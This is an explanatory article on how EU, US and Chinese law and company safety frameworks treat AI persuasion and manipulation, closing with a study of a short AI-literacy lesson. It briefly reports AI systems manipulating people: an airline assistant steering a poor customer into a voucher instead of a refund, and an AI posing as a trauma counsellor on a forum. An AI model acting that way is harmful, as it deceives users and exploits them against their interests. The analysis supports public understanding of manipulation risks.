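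The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can still mislead, depending on how a company presents it, so telling the truth is not a complete defence. But a company can lawfully try to persuade people if it is open about its aims, uses accurate information and leaves them free to weigh it up. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

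Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Authorities must show actual or likely significant harm, but they don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as a vulnerability, and over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment may count too. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

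The harm condition could exclude the case of the airline assistant that talked a customer with very little money into accepting a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The customer's poverty might well qualify as a vulnerability, but a regulator could easily decide that losing $270 is not significant harm. The Commission's criteria include the severity of the harm, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. An airline that did this to 100,000 poor customers would therefore face more legal risk than one that did it once, but the guidelines would still require the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

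That requirement is a serious limitation for elections. A system that misled one voter in 100 could decide a close referendum without significantly harming any individual voter. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and harm to society appears mostly as something that can compound these. Akbulut and colleagues included smaller harms in their experiments partly because these can add up to large-scale harm to society when they affect many people. *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act*, by the democracy network EPD, criticises the guidelines for their lack of concrete examples about elections.

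Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also apply to open-source systems. Research and testing before release are exempt, so a laboratory can study manipulative systems it could not legally sell.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, left the manipulation bans in place but postponed the requirements for election tools. The main rules apply from these dates:

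| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Limits on targeting political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
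| Requirements for AI systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. Providers must therefore assess and manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, but the classification does not ban these systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system falls into this category only if its intended purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, and people are directly exposed to its output. The system does not have to succeed in influencing the vote.

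A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters meets both conditions. A system that targets political ads also meets them, as does an app that recommends parties after asking about a voter's opinions. A social network's general recommender does not, because nobody built it to influence political opinions, even though it may do so. A general-purpose chatbot is also excluded if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice.

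The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of worked examples, also excludes several tools that voters don't interact with directly. A party's AI system does not count as high-risk if it drafts slogans for staff to review, helps choose topics to focus on or predicts who will donate. An academic model of how people vote is not high-risk either.

EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* welcomes the examples but argues that the Commission should treat voter prediction as high-risk when its results feed directly into messages to voters. This distinction is reasonable because the same model of voters can be used for research or for a campaign. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

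The requirements also will not cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a vote-influencing tool before that date and keep selling it largely unchanged without meeting the requirements, though Article 5 would still apply.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, new powers that could help it investigate an assistant that slants its answers. The Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as the best-known chatbots. It can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it and keep data, and it can inspect the company's offices and bring in independent experts. Outsiders, by contrast, need the company's cooperation to measure its assistant's influence. The law doesn't specify whether the access the Office can demand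 includes an experiment in which random groups of users receive different versions of the assistant.

### Political ads and general-purpose models

Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, campaigns may use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as their ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Every political ad must carry a label showing who paid for it. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU.

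These limits do not apply to a campaign that finds the most persuasive message and shows it to everyone. They probably prevent less persuasion than their supporters hope, because tailoring arguments to individuals added only about half a point in the largest experiment. They may do more to stop campaigns from identifying the people most likely to respond.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the underlying models. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. Google, OpenAI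 and Anthropic have signed.

Akbulut and colleagues describe both the Code and the AI Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. But the Code requires a company to look for the risk before anyone is harmed, and the company sets its own risk levels, largely based on what the model can do. The Code is therefore the EU measure most likely to cover a model that is very good at predicting how people will respond, because that skill could enable large-scale manipulation. However, the duty falls on the company that makes the model, not on a campaign or small forecasting service that uses it.

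### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial practices but not against ordinary campaign messages, and the First Amendment protects most political speech.

State laws cover narrower cases. Since 2019, California has banned using bots that pose as human to sell people something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. More than half of the states have laws on deepfakes in elections, although federal courts struck down two of California's in 2025. These laws all concern what a system tells or shows people, so a forecast that only campaign staff see would not break them.

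China restricts the design of recommendation systems more directly. Its 2022 rules forbid companies from using algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require them to let users turn off personalised recommendations. In December 2025, the internet regulator also published draft rules against emotional manipulation by humanlike chatbots. The 2022 rules cover manipulation that algorithms learn by trial and error, which Article 5 covers only when significant harm is likely. But they apply to companies and do little to restrain the state's own influence campaigns, such as those described in GoLaxy's documents.

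### What would make a company act?

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when its models need extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching the level would trigger a safety review before release and stronger protections against misuse.

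Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. The experiments that Akbulut and colleagues describe provided evidence for this assessment. Google did not state in its original reports how often the model used manipulative cues, but the researchers published those figures later. Since the experiments could not ethically cause severe harm, someone at Google has to judge whether the change in beliefs about, say, an investment fund points to severe harm.

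OpenAI moved in the other direction and removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability. A model would have been rated "high" if it was about as persuasive as strong material from a country's most effective campaigners, and OpenAI could not have released it without safeguards that lowered the rating. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework was for severe harms that were measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

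Some evidence supports this decision. The effect of a conversation mostly fades within a year, and the influence campaigns that OpenAI has exposed had trouble finding an audience. But AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters in typed conversations. Under the old framework, OpenAI would at least have had to ask whether that result meant its models had reached "high". By relying on investigations, the company acts only after it notices that someone has started to misuse a model.

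Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions, which focused on weapons and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has instead addressed manipulation through its usage policy and through a constitution for its model, Claude. The usage policy bans deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. This rule applies to what Claude tells its own users. Whether Claude should help a campaign persuade other people depends instead on the likely harm and on the usage policy.

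OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess a risk for which their own frameworks had no threshold.

Any threshold also needs a realistic test. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, a model tries to persuade its target to hand over money. When GPT-4o played the target, it agreed to pay as often as 57% of the time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried the scenario on people, and only 32.4% of those without special training agreed to pay, even though no real money changed hands. The two tests also used different persuading models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company could misjudge the risk if it tests its models only on simulated people.

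### A campaign that tells only the truth

Suppose a referendum campaign has 100 draft messages, all of them true. It pays a forecasting service to predict how much each would shift support, then sends every voter the one predicted to work best. In the earlier example, choosing a message this way with a fairly weak model gained about one percentage point of support, which could decide a close vote.

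In the EU, Article 5 would almost certainly not apply. The service ranks messages by their effect, so the top-ranked message might be the true message that misleads people most, and the court ruling on misleading presentation leaves some room for a complaint. But the complaint would fail without significant harm, and a changed vote is unlikely to count as significant harm.

The high-risk requirements will probably not apply either, even after they take effect in December 2027. The service's best argument for exemption is that voters see the message but not the forecast. This argument is strong, because the Commission's examples already exclude tools that write messages for a party to review. It could still fail, because the Act's own examples of excluded tools are administrative and logistical, and finding the most persuasive message is neither.

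The campaign would have to label its paid ads, but the limits on targeting would not affect it because it sends everyone the same message. None of the American rules described above would stop the campaign.

OpenAI's policy is the strictest in this case, since its ban on political campaigning doesn't depend on whether the messages are true or harmful. If the service ran on an OpenAI model, it could lose its account. Under Anthropic's policy, the result would probably depend on whether the campaign chose different messages for different groups of voters. Google's threshold would not apply, because it depends on how powerful the model is, not on what one customer does with it.

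Changing one fact at a time shows what each rule responds to:

| Change to the case | What could then apply |
|---|---|
| The service also decides which voters see which ad | EU consent rules now, and high-risk requirements from December 2027 |
| A chatbot posing as a neighbour delivers the message | EU duty to disclose that it is an AI, and California's bot law |
| A lender uses the service to sell ruinous loans to people in debt | Article 5(1)(b) |
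| The service's model becomes able to change behaviour on a severe scale | The Code of Practice, and Google's threshold if Google made the model |

The lender's case closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, in which a predictive algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people who live in poor postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. Prediction can therefore be part of an illegal practice, but what makes the practice illegal is using the prediction to exploit someone.

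There are reasonable grounds for leaving prediction itself unregulated. Campaigns have long tested their messages on focus groups, and the European Commission regards lawful political influence as a legitimate part of elections. A ban on forecasting people's reactions would also hamper honest health campaigns. But regulators are unlikely to notice when a service moves from informing a campaign to helping it mislead people, because voters never see the forecasts and so have nothing to complain about.

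### Do labels and limits on data help?

Disclosure is the most common legal protection for users. In the EU, the makers of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake or AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it, so a campaign whose staff approve every message would not have to reveal that AI wrote the messages.

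The evidence suggests that labeling AI-written messages does little to make them less persuasive. Fan and colleagues cite experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which such messages kept their influence even when a label disclosed their source or warned of possible bias. Readers who are still persuaded are not necessarily judging badly, since an argument can be good even if a machine wrote it.

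A more specific warning may reduce persuasion more. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which weakened the chatbot's effect but left most of it in place. Telling people whose interests a chatbot serves may matter more than telling them that it is a chatbot. For example, an airline's assistant could disclose that it has instructions to promote vouchers. Labels can also prevent impersonation. With a label, the forum members who trusted an AI posing as a trauma counsellor would have known that it had no such experience.

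Even less direct evidence supports limits on stored personal data. Facts about a person add so little to a chatbot's persuasiveness that deleting them would probably reduce it only slightly. Such limits would probably help more against fraudsters who search stored data for vulnerable people, and perhaps against assistants that keep months of private messages.

### Fifteen minutes as a language model

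Teaching people how AI systems work is another possible defence. Fan and colleagues built a lesson of about 15 minutes called LLMimic, in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and then choose between two replies to earn a reward. They also see how models pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals and personalisation to persuade.

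In December 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the lesson or a video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured".

The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 65%. This was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be very small. A 42% cut in the odds is also a smaller percentage cut in the number of people persuaded. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the agent that had no cause, which is odds of 0.48. If the average effect held in this scenario, the lesson would have lowered the odds to 0.28, or about 22% of people, so about 10 fewer people in every 100 would have paid.

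The lesson would also have reduced the number of people who gave to the charity. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the donation request, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson seems to make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. Their statistical model implies that roughly 76% of people in the control group gave to the charity. The same cut in the odds would lower that to about 65%, so the number of donors lost would be about the same as the number of payments prevented.

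The amounts are more encouraging. Among people who gave to the charity, those who had taken the lesson gave $72 on average, compared with $63 in the control group. Among people who paid the agent with no cause, the averages were $43 with the lesson and $61 without it. Multiplying these averages by the estimated shares of people who paid gives the average per participant, which barely changes for the charity, at about $47, but falls from about $20 to $9 for the agent with no cause. If that pattern is real, the lesson made people more discerning as well as more resistant. But the money was imaginary, and probably only 10 to 15 people in each group paid the agent with no cause, so a few individuals could have produced the difference.

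People who took the lesson also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and more socially responsible, which Fan and colleagues see as another sign of discernment. These ratings are weaker evidence than people's choices would be. A better test would give people an honest and a manipulative version of the same request and check whether the lesson reduces agreement only with the manipulative one.

It is also unclear why the lesson worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion, and trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The examples of manipulation may only have made people more wary for the next few minutes. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

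EU law would not bring such lessons to most of the people who might need them. The AI Act's duty to support AI literacy, which the European Union reworded in July, covers the staff of companies that make or use AI systems and others who operate the systems for them, but not the customers and voters those systems are used to persuade.
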